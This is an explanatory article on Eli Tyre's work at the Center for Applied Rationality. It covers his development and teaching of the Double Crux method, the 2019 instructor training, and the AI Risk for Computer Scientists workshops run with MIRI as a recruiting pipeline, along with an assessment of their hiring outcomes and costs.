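# Eli Tyre's work at the Center for Applied Rationality and in the AI Risk for Computer Scientists workshops

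## What was CFAR, and what did Eli Tyre do there?

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) is a nonprofit in the San Francisco Bay Area that teaches reasoning techniques at residential workshops. Its staff use "rationality" to mean the skill of forming accurate beliefs and making plans that serve one's aims. Eli Tyre worked there as an instructor and curriculum developer from 2016 to 2020, and by his own account he stayed somewhat involved after that. He worked on ways to help two people who disagree find out why, and he trained other instructors. He also helped staff AI Risk for Computer Scientists (AIRCS), a series of free four-day workshops that CFAR ran from February 2018 to early 2020 with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risk from advanced AI.

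### The workshops and the tie to MIRI

CFAR grew out of MIRI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had found that people struggled to think clearly about the risk from AI and often dismissed it. In 2011 Anna Salamon, who had worked at MIRI since 2008, volunteered to address that problem. According to Issa Rice and Vipul Naik's *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*, the first week-long "minicamp" took place in late May 2011, the organisation incorporated that July as the Feynman Foundation, and it took its present name in July 2012. Its founding is usually dated to 2012, though there is also a case for 2011. CFAR counts Salamon, Julia Galef, Michael "Valentine" Smith and Andrew Critch as its co-founders.

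The standard "mainline" workshop lasted about four and a half days and took applicants from any field. Most had around 32 participants, a few as many as 60. CFAR held seven of them in 2013, nine in 2014 and four in 2015, and by July 2017 it had 909 alumni. Participants paid to come, and their fees covered part of CFAR's running costs. A few of the techniques give the flavour:

- A trigger-action plan ties a concrete cue to a concrete response, so that a good intention does not depend on remembering it at the right moment.
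- The inner simulator is the habit of picturing a plan under way and noticing whether its failure would come as a surprise.
- Goal factoring means writing down everything an activity is supposed to achieve and then asking whether something cheaper would do.
- Internal Double Crux treats a conflict inside one person as if it were a disagreement between two. The example in *Internal Double Crux* is someone who wants to get good at running and also never wants to get up off the couch.

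This training wasn't about AI, and for several years CFAR didn't tie it to any one cause. That changed on 3 December 2016, when Salamon announced a new mission in *CFAR's new focus, and AI Safety*. She wrote that CFAR's staff cared a great deal about AI safety and thought the field lacked good collective thinking more than it lacked people willing to endorse it. CFAR would therefore try to improve the thinking of the fairly small groups working on existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future). She had in mind AI students and researchers, people in effective altruism (a movement that tries to direct careers and money where they do the most good), and "rationality geeks" who wanted to know how thinking works.

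Salamon was at pains to add that CFAR would not recruit people to its own opinions. She called that "signal boosting" and proposed "Brier boosting" instead, after the Brier score, a measure of how accurate a person's forecasts are. (The score is the squared gap between the probability someone gave and what happened, so a lower score is better, and a reader pointed out that the name had it backwards.)

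Some of CFAR's supporters disliked the change. One regular donor expected to stop giving, arguing that staff who work and socialise almost entirely with people worried about AI will be tempted to teach whatever styles of reasoning favour worrying about AI. That seems a fair concern, and Salamon's distinction between skills and opinions does not fully answer it, since such a bias would affect which skills they teach and to whom. In a mission statement published the same month, CFAR described training a few people in an unusually good position to help the world, and another reader asked what evidence there was that they were in such a position.

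Salamon said the general workshops would continue and would get about as much development time as before, partly because she valued an independent community of people working on rationality and partly because CFAR still needed the revenue.

Before 2018, recruiting for MIRI was a small part of CFAR's work. From 2015 CFAR co-ran the MIRI Summer Fellows Program (MSFP), a longer research training programme. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded CFAR, understood the first MSFP to have been relatively successful at finding staff for MIRI. Instructors at ordinary workshops also looked for people who might suit MIRI, but most programmes were not run for that purpose.

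In a review of 2018 and 2019, CFAR (2019) reported that AIRCS took up roughly a third of staff time, and that AIRCS and MSFP together made up about half of all workshop output. The number of workshop days had stayed roughly level for three years, so the new programme must have displaced older ones. This large shift in CFAR's calendar came more than a year after Salamon's announcement, and even then about half of the workshop output went to other things. Tyre remembers AIRCS as an explicit recruitment programme for MIRI.

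### Tyre's part

CFAR lists Tyre among its former staff under the broad title "Research & Special Projects". By October 2018 he was working part-time. He also did contract work for MIRI, Lightcone Infrastructure and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative. As of early 2026 he was head of strategy at Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies how well AI models can hack and how far people can control them.

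Colleagues credited only a few pieces of work to Tyre by name. One is a class called "Finding Cruxes", which taught people to examine the structure of their own beliefs. Duncan Sabien, another CFAR instructor, says in *Double Crux*, a chapter of CFAR's handbook, that Tyre was the class's main developer and that no written version existed at the time. Another is an experimental weekend workshop that Tyre led in January 2019 in Bodega Bay, north of San Francisco, for a dozen mentors from among CFAR's alumni. According to a CFAR newsletter that spring, the mentors tried out a new curriculum by generating disagreements and searching for the beliefs underneath them, and they practiced smaller skills such as paraphrasing. CFAR thought it might repeat the experiment.

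Both of these belong to the method on which Tyre spent most of his published effort.

### Double Crux

CFAR originated Double Crux, and Sabien explained it to the public in a 2016 essay on LessWrong, a web forum where much of this community writes. LessWrong's *Double Crux* page credits Tyre with having spent a lot of time developing the method. In *The Basic Double Crux pattern*, a post from around 2020, Tyre goes further and calls himself the person affiliated with CFAR who has taught it the most and "done the most work with it". He qualifies a similar claim with "probably" in another post, *Some things I think about Double Crux and related topics*. The claim is plausible, given the class and the alumni weekend. But Sabien's essay named six people who were experimenting with the method (Tyre, Galef, Critch, Salamon, Kenzi Amodei and Sabien himself), so the early work was a group effort.

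When two people disagree about a claim A, a crux for one of them is a belief B that, if it changed, would change that person's mind about A. A double crux is a B that they also disagree about and that could change either person's mind about A. For Sabien, the pair succeed once they accept the same if-then statements, even if they still disagree about A. For example, they might agree that schools should have uniforms if uniforms prevent bullying, and should not if they don't. Their remaining disagreement is about whether uniforms prevent bullying, which someone can study.

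The handbook gives a procedure in five steps.

1. Find a disagreement. It may be a plain yes against no, or a gap in confidence, say 60% against 90%.
2. Operationalise it, which means swapping the vague question for a specific one. Whether a person should be more outgoing becomes whether that person should have said hello to Steve in the office yesterday morning.
3. Look for double cruxes. Each person can list their own cruxes and compare, or the two can make claims aloud and say what would lead them to give those claims up.
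4. "Resonate". Imagine the crux settled one way and then the other, and check for unspoken hesitations about whether the conclusion would really follow.
5. Repeat, with B as the new disagreement, until the pair reach a fact they can check or an experiment they can run.

Tyre regards this procedure as an early attempt and does not endorse it, at least not as a way to steer a conversation. In his experience, two people usually find a double crux when one makes a point and the other stops to ask, "is that a crux for me?", and seldom by comparing lists. So he teaches four moves built around that question. He has beginners practise them by facilitating someone else's disagreement, because steering a conversation is hard enough without examining one's own beliefs at the same time.

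His worked example is deliberately silly. Barbra thinks that nobody should drink tea, and Alex thinks that more people should. The facilitator asks Barbra why, and she answers that tea causes cancer. The facilitator repeats this back to check that it is what she meant, then asks whether she would be fine with people drinking tea if it didn't cause cancer. She would, so the cancer claim is a crux for her. The facilitator then asks Alex whether tea causes cancer. Alex thinks that's crazy, but agrees to turn against tea if it does. The claim is therefore a crux for both of them, which makes it a double crux. They can now start the process again, with a disagreement about a medical fact instead of about what people should drink.

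The convenient sequence of answers is yes, yes, no, yes. If Alex had agreed that tea causes cancer, that claim could not be what divides them. If Alex had been ready to recommend tea regardless, the claim would be only Barbra's crux, and the facilitator would need to try another point. Real conversations rarely go so smoothly. Each step can take fifteen minutes, largely because people explain themselves in long paragraphs and someone has to condense these into a sentence that the speaker will accept. Tyre likes to set aside at least four hours to facilitate a serious disagreement. He spends most of that time dealing with defensiveness and translating between the two people's ways of seeing things, and less of it searching for cruxes.

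#### Where it runs into trouble

One reader of Sabien's essay asked how B could explain A if B implies A and not-B implies not-A, since that makes the two equivalent. But the two conditionals hold only given everything else a person believes. "Tea causes cancer" and "nobody should drink tea" are different claims, and Barbra would accept or reject them together only because cancer is her sole objection to tea.

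The worry is justified in some cases, however. A man who had practised the four moves in one of Tyre's online sessions reported on a disagreement about whether advertising is bad on balance. He and his partner settled on the crux of how bad the bad parts of advertising are. This crux passes every check, but it does little more than restate the original question. In response, Tyre added a paragraph to his post and admitted that he was not sure what would have helped. A pair can use the four moves to establish that a statement is a crux, but they still need judgement to pick one worth pursuing.

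People also object that their opinions rest on dozens of considerations, none of which would change their mind on its own. Tyre replies that if a view depended on 50 independent factors, it would be odd for most of them to point one way for Alice and the other way for Bob. (If each were a coin toss, the chance of 35 or more landing on Alice's side would be about one in 300, and Bob would need the same luck in the opposite direction.) So the factors are probably not independent. Some deeper belief leads Alice to read them all one way and Bob the other, and that belief is the crux. This is a good argument about strong disagreements, but it is much weaker when two people are at 60% and 40%, because many small, unrelated differences could explain the gap. Even when such a belief exists, the two people may be unable to put it into words.

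Getting people to answer the questions can also be difficult, because the second and fourth moves require them to suppose, for a moment, that they are wrong about something they care about. A commenter predicted that in a dispute about vaccines and autism, both sides would refuse. Tyre conceded much of this, writing that some people probably cannot do it and that it gets harder for everyone as a conversation heats up. In public, admitting that X would matter can also sound like endorsing X.

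He gave an example from that same week in 2020. He had been talking with someone about the Black Lives Matter protests and asked, in effect, whether it would change that person's view if the leaders were wrong about what their actions would achieve. The conversation drifted from the question twice. When Tyre gently pointed this out, they worked out why. The other person saw the protests both as a strategy for social change and as an expression of long-endured pain, and a flaw in the strategy didn't affect the second. Pressing for a yes or no would have forced a false answer. Tyre said he had learned something too, because he had thought of the protests only as strategy. He also called the conversation "easy mode", since he knew the person well and they shared the same vocabulary.

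A reader of the handbook had a different complaint, after watching people with no medical knowledge use Double Crux to try to settle whether a surgeon was cutting correctly. They looked for cruxes among their existing beliefs when they needed a textbook. This looks like a misuse of the method, which is supposed to end in a checkable question, but the handbook devotes much more space to finding the question than to answering it.

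#### Does it work?

Sabien wrote that Double Crux had "yet to receive formal study", but he pointed to related research. Aumann's agreement theorem shows that perfectly rational reasoners should, under idealised assumptions, come to agree, so a lasting disagreement is a sign that someone has information or reasoning that the other lacks. Psychologists have found that people take in unwelcome information more readily when they see objectivity as the measure of success than when they see themselves as defenders of a position. Such findings support the attitude that Double Crux requires, but they don't show whether searching for a shared crux adds anything beyond two people listening carefully to each other.

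Tyre hears that doubt often and partly agrees with it. He thinks low-level habits, such as curiosity and paraphrasing, matter most, and he spends most of his training time on them. But he defends the full method as a very efficient way to work through a disagreement when it succeeds. His figures are also impressions. He estimates that about half of disagreements disappear once people make them specific, and that about 60% of the power of Double Crux comes from being specific. If that is roughly right, people can get much of the benefit without ever looking for a crux. Informal trials by others have had mixed results. A Chicago meetup group that tried the method soon after Sabien's essay came out reported moderate success, though the conversations mostly broke down after the first crux.

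CFAR taught Double Crux at its workshops in a class of 55 to 70 minutes, and Tyre does not believe that most participants picked up the knack of finding double cruxes from it. He thought he could teach the basics in about three hours, but he was "highly skeptical" that one person could pass the more important skills to another except in person and roughly one-on-one. He thought the class was good at spreading the word "crux" and the idea behind it.

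### The 2019 instructor training

CFAR needed instructors because its skills could be passed on only in person. In spring 2019, two years after training its first group of instructors, it began training a second group with a retreat in Bodega Bay. Tyre led the programme with Brienne Yudkowsky (now Logan Strohl), a researcher and instructor at CFAR.

The two of them wanted more than good teaching of the existing classes. CFAR's staff felt that the curriculum was due for an overhaul, and the candidates were to do original research on open questions about how people think. CFAR called this skill "original seeing", which roughly means looking at a thing directly instead of through other people's concepts. Candidates were also to become fluent in one particular area and get some practice by assisting at workshops.

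By the end of the summer, the first phase was over and 20 candidates had advanced to the second and final phase. Their tasks, which CFAR (2019) called "quests", were to master and improve core parts of the curriculum, write their own lesson plans, and work on whatever was keeping each of them from becoming a full instructor. After two days of rehearsal and feedback, a few of them helped at the mainline workshop in July, where they taught some core classes jointly with staff and presented two new ones.

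Participants at that July workshop gave an average of 9.6 out of 10 when asked whether they were glad they had come, the best result since January 2016. This rating doesn't measure how well the training worked, because the question concerned the whole workshop, only a few of the candidates were there, and regular staff shared the teaching. At most it suggests that letting candidates teach did no obvious harm.

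In its review that December, CFAR wrote that the programme seemed to have gone well. It credited partly the quality of the group and partly Tyre and Yudkowsky's curriculum, which it said had met its aim of getting people to think and research in an original way "to a surprising-to-all-of-us degree". That surprise makes the judgement somewhat more credible, because it suggests that CFAR had not expected so much success. Still, CFAR was assessing its own course, and the review gave no examples of the research that the candidates produced. CFAR looked forward to having them as guest instructors and had planned for them to help at four more mainline workshops, the last of them in early March 2020. The pandemic then stopped large in-person events, so the new instructors had only a few months to use what they had learned.

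## How did an AIRCS workshop work, and how was it tied to hiring?

AIRCS looked much like a mainline CFAR workshop with a smaller group and a second subject. Participants spent the four days at CFAR's house in Bodega Bay, a former bed-and-breakfast two hours' drive from Berkeley. According to the workshop's web page, MIRI's *AI Risk for Computer Scientists*, the organisers covered food, lodging and travel from anywhere in the world. (Other announcements say four and a half days, or five. One participant counted four days and five nights.)

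A typical workshop had about 15 participants. MIRI counted eight workshops in 2018 and eight in 2019, and planned ten for 2020. A CFAR organiser said there were about nine a year.

The material was roughly half rationality and half alignment. The rationality half drew loosely on CFAR's usual classes. The alignment half covered forecasting, where different researchers think the technical problems lie, and possible paths for research. The organisers kept changing the mix, and later workshops included more on AI and on the particular mistakes people make when they talk about it.

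One CFAR instructor said that participants at AIRCS were constantly confused about what "good" means, which rarely happened elsewhere. They would ask whether they should replace their own central goal with a list of "ethical" goals they had recently heard about, or whether a sentence like "x is good" means anything. The instructor would point at a nearby tree. "Tree" can mean a member of a biological category, the object standing there, or a particular arrangement of particles, and people use the word without trouble as long as they keep track of which they mean. "Good" needs the same care, because a goal can be good by society's standards, by a person's present preferences, or by the preferences that person would have after more thought. The instructor considered teaching a class on this but expected it to make some of the engineers nervous because it would look a lot like philosophy.

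MIRI drew participants largely from communities whose style of thinking it thought suited the problem. It gave the example of functional programmers, who build software from functions much like those in mathematics. MIRI also had a practical reason to recruit them, because a significant part of its own work was in Haskell, a functional language, as it noted in its fundraising post that December (MIRI, 2019). Edward Kmett, a prominent Haskell developer who joined MIRI in 2018, attended eight to ten of the workshops, partly to learn which ways of talking about AI risk worked on the kind of people he knew. Buck Shlegeris, the MIRI researcher who handled admissions, called the workshops "slightly badly named" because not everyone who attended was a computer scientist.

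People sometimes confuse AIRCS with "CFAR for ML" (machine learning), a one-off workshop that CFAR ran in September 2016 without MIRI as a co-organizer. A grant from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, paid for it. The workshop had 23 participants and consisted of most of a standard CFAR workshop followed by a day of discussion about alignment.

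### From application to rejection

MIRI had a particular need for an event like this. Its *2018 Update* (2018) announced that it would keep most of its research private by default. Among other downsides, this would make it harder to attract and evaluate new researchers, since outsiders could no longer read the work or try collaborating on it. MIRI said it would try hard to offset this, and it recommended AIRCS to possible recruits as a way to get a sense of its culture. It was looking for people about as capable as a high-end Google programmer and did not require a PhD or experience in machine learning.

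The fullest account of the process from an applicant comes from Arthur, who posts on LessWrong as ArthurRainbow. He was a French computer scientist with a research background in logic and automata theory, and he wanted an internship at MIRI. He published his recollections after MIRI had turned him down, and he warned readers that this had probably affected his view. Several people who had been there corrected him on details. For instance, he remembered one speaker as being glad that nobody had managed to simulate a worm's nervous system, but the speaker replied that he had never thought so and wished more neuroscientists were working on it. Arthur answered that he was starting to be frightened by how much he had got wrong. His outline of the selection process is more reliable, because Shlegeris, his recruiter, went through the post almost point by point and did not dispute that outline.

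In February 2019 Arthur saw a post in which Shlegeris urged software engineers in effective altruism to apply to MIRI. Arthur was not quite a member of that movement and not quite a software engineer, but he decided to let MIRI judge. The steps were these:

1. An online quiz from Triplebyte, a company that screened programmers. Arthur found it very easy.
2. Two calls of an hour each with a MIRI researcher. The first was about his background and his reasons for applying, and he said openly that he wasn't convinced AI was a serious risk. The second was technical and included a short programming exercise.
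3. A programming task of 14 hours over two days, for which MIRI paid him. Two hours of it earned him more than a French PhD student makes in a day.
4. The AIRCS workshop, to which MIRI invited him before he had done the programming task.
5. An email from Shlegeris half a week after the workshop, saying that MIRI did not want to move forward with him "right now".

Arthur was puzzled that the invitation came before his test result. Shlegeris explained that he had thought Arthur very likely to do well on the test, and Arthur did. Shlegeris's best guess before the workshop was that Arthur knew too little about AI safety to be a good fit immediately, but he saw the invitation as a gamble on a good programmer. He thought the workshop showed that his guess was right. He also confirmed that it had made the difference to whether MIRI would make an offer then, so for Arthur, at least, AIRCS was the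 last stage of a job interview.

### The sessions

Arthur remembers classes of about 70 minutes with 20-minute breaks between them. Staff split the participants into two, three or four groups, repeated each class for every group, and reshuffled the groups so that all the participants met each other. The groups were small enough for real discussion. In other sessions, participants could teach whatever they liked, and people chose category theory, quantum circuits and Haskell.

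The rationality classes covered Double Crux, the inner simulator and other standard CFAR techniques. Participants practised on a problem of their own, either about AI or from their personal lives. Arthur, who had no idea how to start on an AI problem, chose personal ones. The instructor usually ran out of time before reaching everybody.

The Double Crux class seems to have helped Arthur somewhat. Just after it, he had a long conversation with staff about whether human-level AI was coming soon. One person had told him that the field was fewer than ten breakthroughs away. Arthur thought those breakthroughs might need decades of basic research, which companies would not fund and universities were losing the means to fund. He realized that much of his disagreement with the staff was about the future of research in general, which he was much more pessimistic about than they were. The class was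 meant to produce this kind of result, but he wasn't sure whether it had done so here.

Shlegeris taught a class on AI timelines. As Arthur recalls it, Shlegeris multiplied the number of neurons in a brain by how often they fire, scaled that up to all the animals that have lived, and compared the totals with the number and speed of the world's computers. By these figures, a current supercomputer should be able to simulate a person, and a future one should be able to rerun evolution, but nobody had done anything like this. Shlegeris then asked the group, as he often did, what was wrong with the argument.

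Arthur answered that a simulation would need the environment and the interactions between creatures as well as the brains. Shlegeris was trying to draw out disagreement, but Arthur kept a stronger objection to himself. He used to teach programming, and the talk reminded him of students who ask why their program doesn't work when they have given no reason why it should. Someone still has to write the software, however much computing power is available, so he didn't think it needed explaining that nobody had simulated evolution. He thought this would be hard to get across, and added that saying it probably wouldn't have helped his chances of being recruited.

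The staff took care over how people might react to the subject. In one session, Salamon asked participants why thinking about AI risk could be a bad idea, and they listed panic and the danger of helping to build the thing they feared. Arthur also thought she had set a rule against discussing AI safety with people who hadn't asked to hear about it. Salamon and Shlegeris both said there was no such rule, though Salamon said she usually follows a similar one herself because people often do better when they can take in a difficult topic at their own pace.

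By the end, Arthur still didn't know what a person could concretely do about alignment, or what MIRI would want a developer for. A staff member suggested that he read discussions on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for technical research, and write down any ideas he had. MIRI's privacy policy must have been partly responsible for his confusion, since the staff could hardly describe the work he was applying to do.

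### Circling

Circling surprised newcomers more than any other activity. It is a guided group conversation in which people describe what they feel and notice about one another in the moment. One person might say that another seems defensive, and the other might answer that it feels more like righteousness. Arthur's workshop had two small-group circles in the first two days and a long one with everybody on the third. Another participant asked why they were doing this when they had only four days and were supposed to be talking about AI. Arthur decided to trust the organisers and wait for the point to become clear. He never felt sure that it had, though he thought Circling resembled the reflective writing he already did on his blog.

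Tyre recalled in 2025 that Circling was about a fourth of the content. That may be a little high for Arthur's workshop. If there were five or six classes a day, a fourth of the four days would be the length of five or six classes. The three circles would have taken that long only if the last was very long. But Tyre was recalling a whole series of workshops after more than five years, and by either account Circling took up a lot of a short programme.

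In late 2019, one CFAR staff member defended Circling by writing that many promising people in their community were bad at sensing what others were feeling. The staff member thought this mattered for research because early hunches about which line of inquiry is exciting are often nonverbal too. Another, speaking personally, defended Circling as practice with feedback, in which a person guesses what someone else feels, says so, and hears at once whether the guess was right. Over thousands of hours, that could plausibly build a skill.

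A sceptical reader asked why the feedback should be reliable, and whether a skill learned in a circle would carry over to ordinary life. The reader also pointed out that nobody had checked whether experienced practitioners were better at reading people. These are good questions, and the one about reliability is especially hard to answer for AIRCS, because the feedback is only useful if people report their feelings truthfully, and some participants hoped that others in the circle would hire them.

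### Judging people while trying to help them

Tyre described this problem from the staff's side. He called the workshops part of an extended interview process in which staff and participants assessed each other. He said they also introduced newcomers, to some extent, to the culture of MIRI and the rationalist community around it. Yet the setting was far less formal and more vulnerable than a normal interview. Staff were trying to help participants on the participants' own terms, including with philosophical confusions and inner conflicts, while also judging whether they would fit in.

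Tyre thought these aims were compatible but sometimes in tension. A staff member might spend days in deep, supportive personal conversation with someone, then sit in a meeting where the staff fairly quickly ruled that person out. He wrote that this could feel callous. According to Tyre, the staff discussed the tension at the time and on the whole handled it well, and he knew of no participant they had exploited or treated badly. He said most people had a good experience whether or not MIRI hired them, and those who did not have a good one mostly felt they had wasted their time. He also said he could have missed things, and he asked anyone who knew of them to come forward.

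It bothered Arthur that the staff asked for his candour while they were deciding about him. His complaint fits neither of Tyre's groups, because he did not think he had wasted his time or that anyone had harmed him. He said repeatedly that he appreciated the workshop and that the staff cared about the participants. But he understood Circling as a request to be as honest as possible about his feelings. The exercises called for a real personal problem, and his largest one was that he needed a salary. The instructor helping him with it might later give an opinion on whether he should get one. On the last day he had to fill in a feedback form about the workshop, which for him was part of a job interview, without yet knowing the result. He kept wondering how to talk about these things, which made the workshop hard to enjoy.

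When Arthur first raised this, someone from MIRI told him to treat the event as a place to socialise and perhaps make contacts. He believed the staff saw it that way and that nobody was taking notes on him. But he didn't think their attitude changed what the workshop was, and the email half a week later supports his view.

During a trip to the beach he told Shlegeris as well, and suggested that MIRI warn applicants in advance. Shlegeris later wrote that the situation was awkward and that he wished he knew how to handle it better. His main strategy was to be as open as he could, and he thought he already gave such a warning. Arthur acknowledged that he might have forgotten it. Shlegeris also said that "being asked to be as honest as possible" was a pretty bad description of Circling. The facilitators may not have meant to ask for that, but a hopeful applicant could easily hear the invitation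 that way.

Salamon thanked Arthur for describing what had distressed him and said his comments made sense to her. She thought that job applications were perhaps always a bit awkward and that the staff were slowly improving the format as feedback came in.

Arthur replied to Shlegeris that the recruiter may have overestimated how much he had conveyed. It would have helped Arthur to know beforehand that MIRI already doubted he had the background, and he did not recall anyone telling him. A clearer warning would have solved that problem but left the conflict itself in place. Removing the conflict would have required keeping the people who taught and facilitated out of the hiring decision, or giving applicants their answer before they came. Arthur half-suggested the second, but MIRI was using the workshop to reach that answer, so deciding earlier would have meant giving up a large part of what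 it wanted from AIRCS.

The conflict also makes the organisers' reports of satisfaction harder to interpret. MIRI (2018) wrote in September 2018 that participants reported really enjoying the workshops, and a year later it called AIRCS an experience that participants love. If other applicants also filled in their forms before hearing about a job, some of them had a motive to be generous. Arthur says he put most of his criticisms in his form anyway. A reader familiar with similar events guessed that the job question weighed on him more than on the typical participant.

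### Was the purpose plain?

Tyre called the recruiting purpose "extremely explicit" because the website stated it. He also believed that all or most participants had done a technical interview before they were invited, but he left it to Shlegeris to confirm this.

MIRI's blog posts from when the workshops were running largely support him. In September 2018 MIRI described a series of invitation-only workshops aimed at potential future hires with strong engineering backgrounds. Two months later it wrote that AIRCS was open only to people whom Shlegeris judged "probably above MIRI's technical hiring bar". In December 2019 it told donors that it typically drew its hires and job trials from the series.

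The workshop's web page gives less support to Tyre's claim that the website was explicit about hiring. The version updated in 2023 invites people who are technically adept and keen to think about AI risk, and it does not mention hiring. Neither does the application form, MIRI's *Apply*, although it asks for a GitHub profile (where programmers display their code) and a LinkedIn page. Both date from after the workshops had stopped, so the wording may have been different when Tyre was on the staff, but on this evidence his claim rests on his memory.

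Arthur recalls participants at the workshop asking why MIRI was paying for everyone's food and travel. The answers he heard were that the field needed outside ideas, that some participants might go on to work on AI safety at MIRI or elsewhere, and that the field would have people to call on if it ever needed many at once. Some participants were complete newcomers who had come out of curiosity.

Salamon told Arthur that AIRCS was only partly a MIRI recruiting programme, and that the staff hoped participants would go on to various careers in AI safety. The 2018 post that mentioned the hiring bar also said that the workshops' scope was wider than hiring for MIRI. MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) gave the workshops' aims as starting good discussions and helping participants work out whether and how to contribute, and in the process learning whether they might want to join MIRI or another group.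 CFAR also had purposes of its own. In *We run the Center for Applied Rationality, AMA* (2019), which announced a public question session, CFAR said that it did a lot of recruiting and education for alignment research but wouldn't be happy doing only that. One organiser spoke in the session of using AIRCS workshops as "sandboxes", small temporary cultures for finding out what conditions help research to flourish.

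The two organisations had somewhat different reasons for taking part, which explains most of the disagreement. Salamon wrote in 2021 that MIRI had covered the direct expenses and lent researchers to help run the workshops in order to recruit for particular research programmes. When MIRI ended those programmes, it no longer had that reason to pay, and she said this, more than the pandemic, was the main reason AIRCS had not resumed. So Tyre's description is accurate about why MIRI paid for the workshops, but too narrow to cover everything the staff were trying to do.

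He is probably also right that job applicants knew they were being assessed, as Arthur certainly did. It is less clear that everyone else knew. If Shlegeris followed the admission rule that MIRI described in 2018, MIRI had already judged every participant good enough to consider hiring, including those who came out of curiosity.

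## Did the workshops bring people into alignment research?

By December 2019, after nearly two years of AIRCS, 12 of its graduates had taken jobs or internships in technical safety research, according to CFAR. As far as CFAR could tell, the workshops had played a "non-trivial causal role" in nine of those cases. MIRI had hired six graduates and had more in its hiring pipeline. Others went to the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, to OpenAI's alignment team, and to Ought, a nonprofit research lab. Three of the 12 were no longer employed as alignment researchers, though two of those three had been interns.

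The workshops probably brought a few people into the field, though it is much harder to say how many would have come anyway. About half of them joined an organisation that largely abandoned its main research programme a year later.

### How much is 12?

CFAR did not say how many people had attended, so these rates are rough estimates. Nine workshops a year with 15 places each make 270 places over two years. About 4% of those places led to a job or internship, and about 3% led to one in which CFAR saw a role for AIRCS. MIRI counted eight workshops a year, which makes 240 places, about 5% of which led to a job or internship. The rate per person must be somewhat higher, because many alumni came more than once. If returning alumni took a quarter of the 270 places, about 200 people attended and 6% of them found a job or internship.

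The count was also early. CFAR noted that such programmes often take a couple of years to have their effect, and people who attended in the autumn of 2019 had little time to apply for anything before the count. But MIRI had picked participants partly with hiring in mind, so at least one of them was likely to end up there.

At the end of 2017, MIRI set out to hire around ten research staff in two years. By December 2019 it had a net gain of eight, with a ninth due in February, which would bring the research team to 20. If all six AIRCS graduates joined that team and stayed, they made up about two thirds of its growth.

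CFAR had given a more modest account four months earlier, in August 2019. It counted eight alumni with new full-time jobs in AI safety, roughly half of whom said that AIRCS had played a substantial role, and several others who had gone into internships. Together they come close to the 12 counted in December, so the two counts probably cover mostly the same people. But CFAR used a looser standard for crediting AIRCS in December, when it judged that the workshops had mattered at least non-trivially in nine cases, interns included. The August figure of about four is probably a better starting point than nine for estimating how many careers AIRCS changed in an important way.

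These results may have cost CFAR about $160,000 for each of the nine cases. Timothy Telleen-Lawton (2019), who wrote CFAR's public updates, put its 2018 revenue at about $2.2 million. If CFAR spent that much in each of the two years, and a third of the money went to AIRCS, as a third of its staff time did, the workshops cost it about $1.5 million. This crude estimate leaves out MIRI's spending and puts no value on anything else that participants gained.

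The work also wore people out. Staff spent about a third of their workdays at various workshops, where they worked nearly all their waking hours. Of the 13 long-term employees who had left CFAR by the end of 2019, five gave burnout as a substantial reason. Those who remained had little time to get better at their jobs.

### What would have happened anyway?

In the same December review, CFAR also counted 66 technical alignment researchers at MIRI, FHI, the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, and the alignment teams at DeepMind and OpenAI. Of these, 38 had attended "a workshop of some sort", and workshops seemed to have had a non-trivial causal role in the careers of at least 15.

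The figure of 38 covers every kind of workshop over many years, so AIRCS accounts for only some of it. CFAR claimed a role in "at least" 15 of the 38 careers, so attendance often made no known difference. The Bay Area's alignment researchers and CFAR's alumni belonged to much the same social circle, and many of those researchers would have attended a CFAR event eventually, whether or not it affected their careers.

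CFAR had looked into this overlap before AIRCS existed. Its impact report (CFAR, 2017) described interviews with alumni whose work seemed especially valuable. All 12 who worked directly on AI safety knew about the topic before they came to CFAR, and for eight of them it was already a major focus. Some had already collaborated with MIRI on research. CFAR did not introduce these people to the problem, though they may still have benefited from attending.

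The interviewers asked each person what "counterfactual you", who had never met CFAR, would be doing now. This was sensible because people like to be agreeable, which would favor a yes if they were simply asked whether CFAR had helped. The pleasant answer to the counterfactual question is that they would be doing valuable things anyway, which gives CFAR less credit. CFAR had approached 29 people who seemed plausibly influenced by it, and left out five because it apparently hadn't affected their path much.

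Even a detailed account may not show whether a workshop brought someone into alignment research. Benya Fallenstein, who became a leading researcher at MIRI, had collaborated with MIRI while at the University of Vienna, and they had discussed hiring her full-time. She was very hesitant, for reasons she found hard to put into words. Shortly after a CFAR workshop in July 2013, she talked it through with a staff member, using goal factoring among other techniques, and worked out why leaving her PhD felt so bad. The problems turned out to be fixable, and she took the job. CFAR clearly helped, but MIRI already wanted her and she already knew the work. Without that help, she might have joined a year later or might never have joined.

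AIRCS makes the problem worse because it was also a stage in hiring. Arthur recounts in *AIRCS Workshop* that he was already a candidate at MIRI when he went to Bodega Bay. If MIRI had hired him, he would have counted as an AIRCS graduate whom MIRI hired. CFAR could even reasonably have claimed a causal role, since the workshop decided the outcome, but he had first been recruited through a post by Shlegeris. AIRCS partly helped MIRI choose among candidates, which is different from adding researchers to the field. CFAR listed this help as a benefit too, hoping that MIRI would make better hires if it knew people better.

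A programme can influence many people who would have entered the field anyway. The organisers of an online alignment course that ran in 2022 later found 123 of its graduates working more or less full-time on AI safety, up from 18 at the start. They estimated that only 20 of the 123 would not have been doing so without the course. They thought it had helped the others mainly by getting them there faster or making them better at the work. If the same were true of AIRCS, most of the people in CFAR's nine cases would have gone into alignment research without the workshops, though the workshops would still have helped them.

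CFAR wrote that neither its staff nor the participants were very good at predicting what would have happened without CFAR, even in the clearest cases. It hoped to hire someone to help gather data and was forming an outside board to publish reviews of its progress. It also promised to explain its estimates "soon" in a *2019 Impact Data* document. Telleen-Lawton's list of updates up to 20 December 2019 includes a financial overview but not this document, though the list ends soon after the promise and the document may have come out later. Without it, outsiders can't check how CFAR decided that nine of the 12 cases counted.

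#### An outside survey

The closest thing to an independent check is Open Philanthropy's survey of 217 people, conducted between September and November 2020. Most of them worked on, or were interested in, "longtermist" causes, those meant to improve the long-run future, including AI safety. Open Philanthropy asked them what had most increased the good they expected to do. It placed CFAR in a second tier of influences, which scored near the top on some measures and much lower on others, and credited both the main workshops and CFAR's support for AIRCS and the summer fellowship. Fewer than 16 respondents named CFAR among their top four factors, but answers were so scattered that CFAR still ranked fourth among the organisations, people and writings that the analysts tracked.

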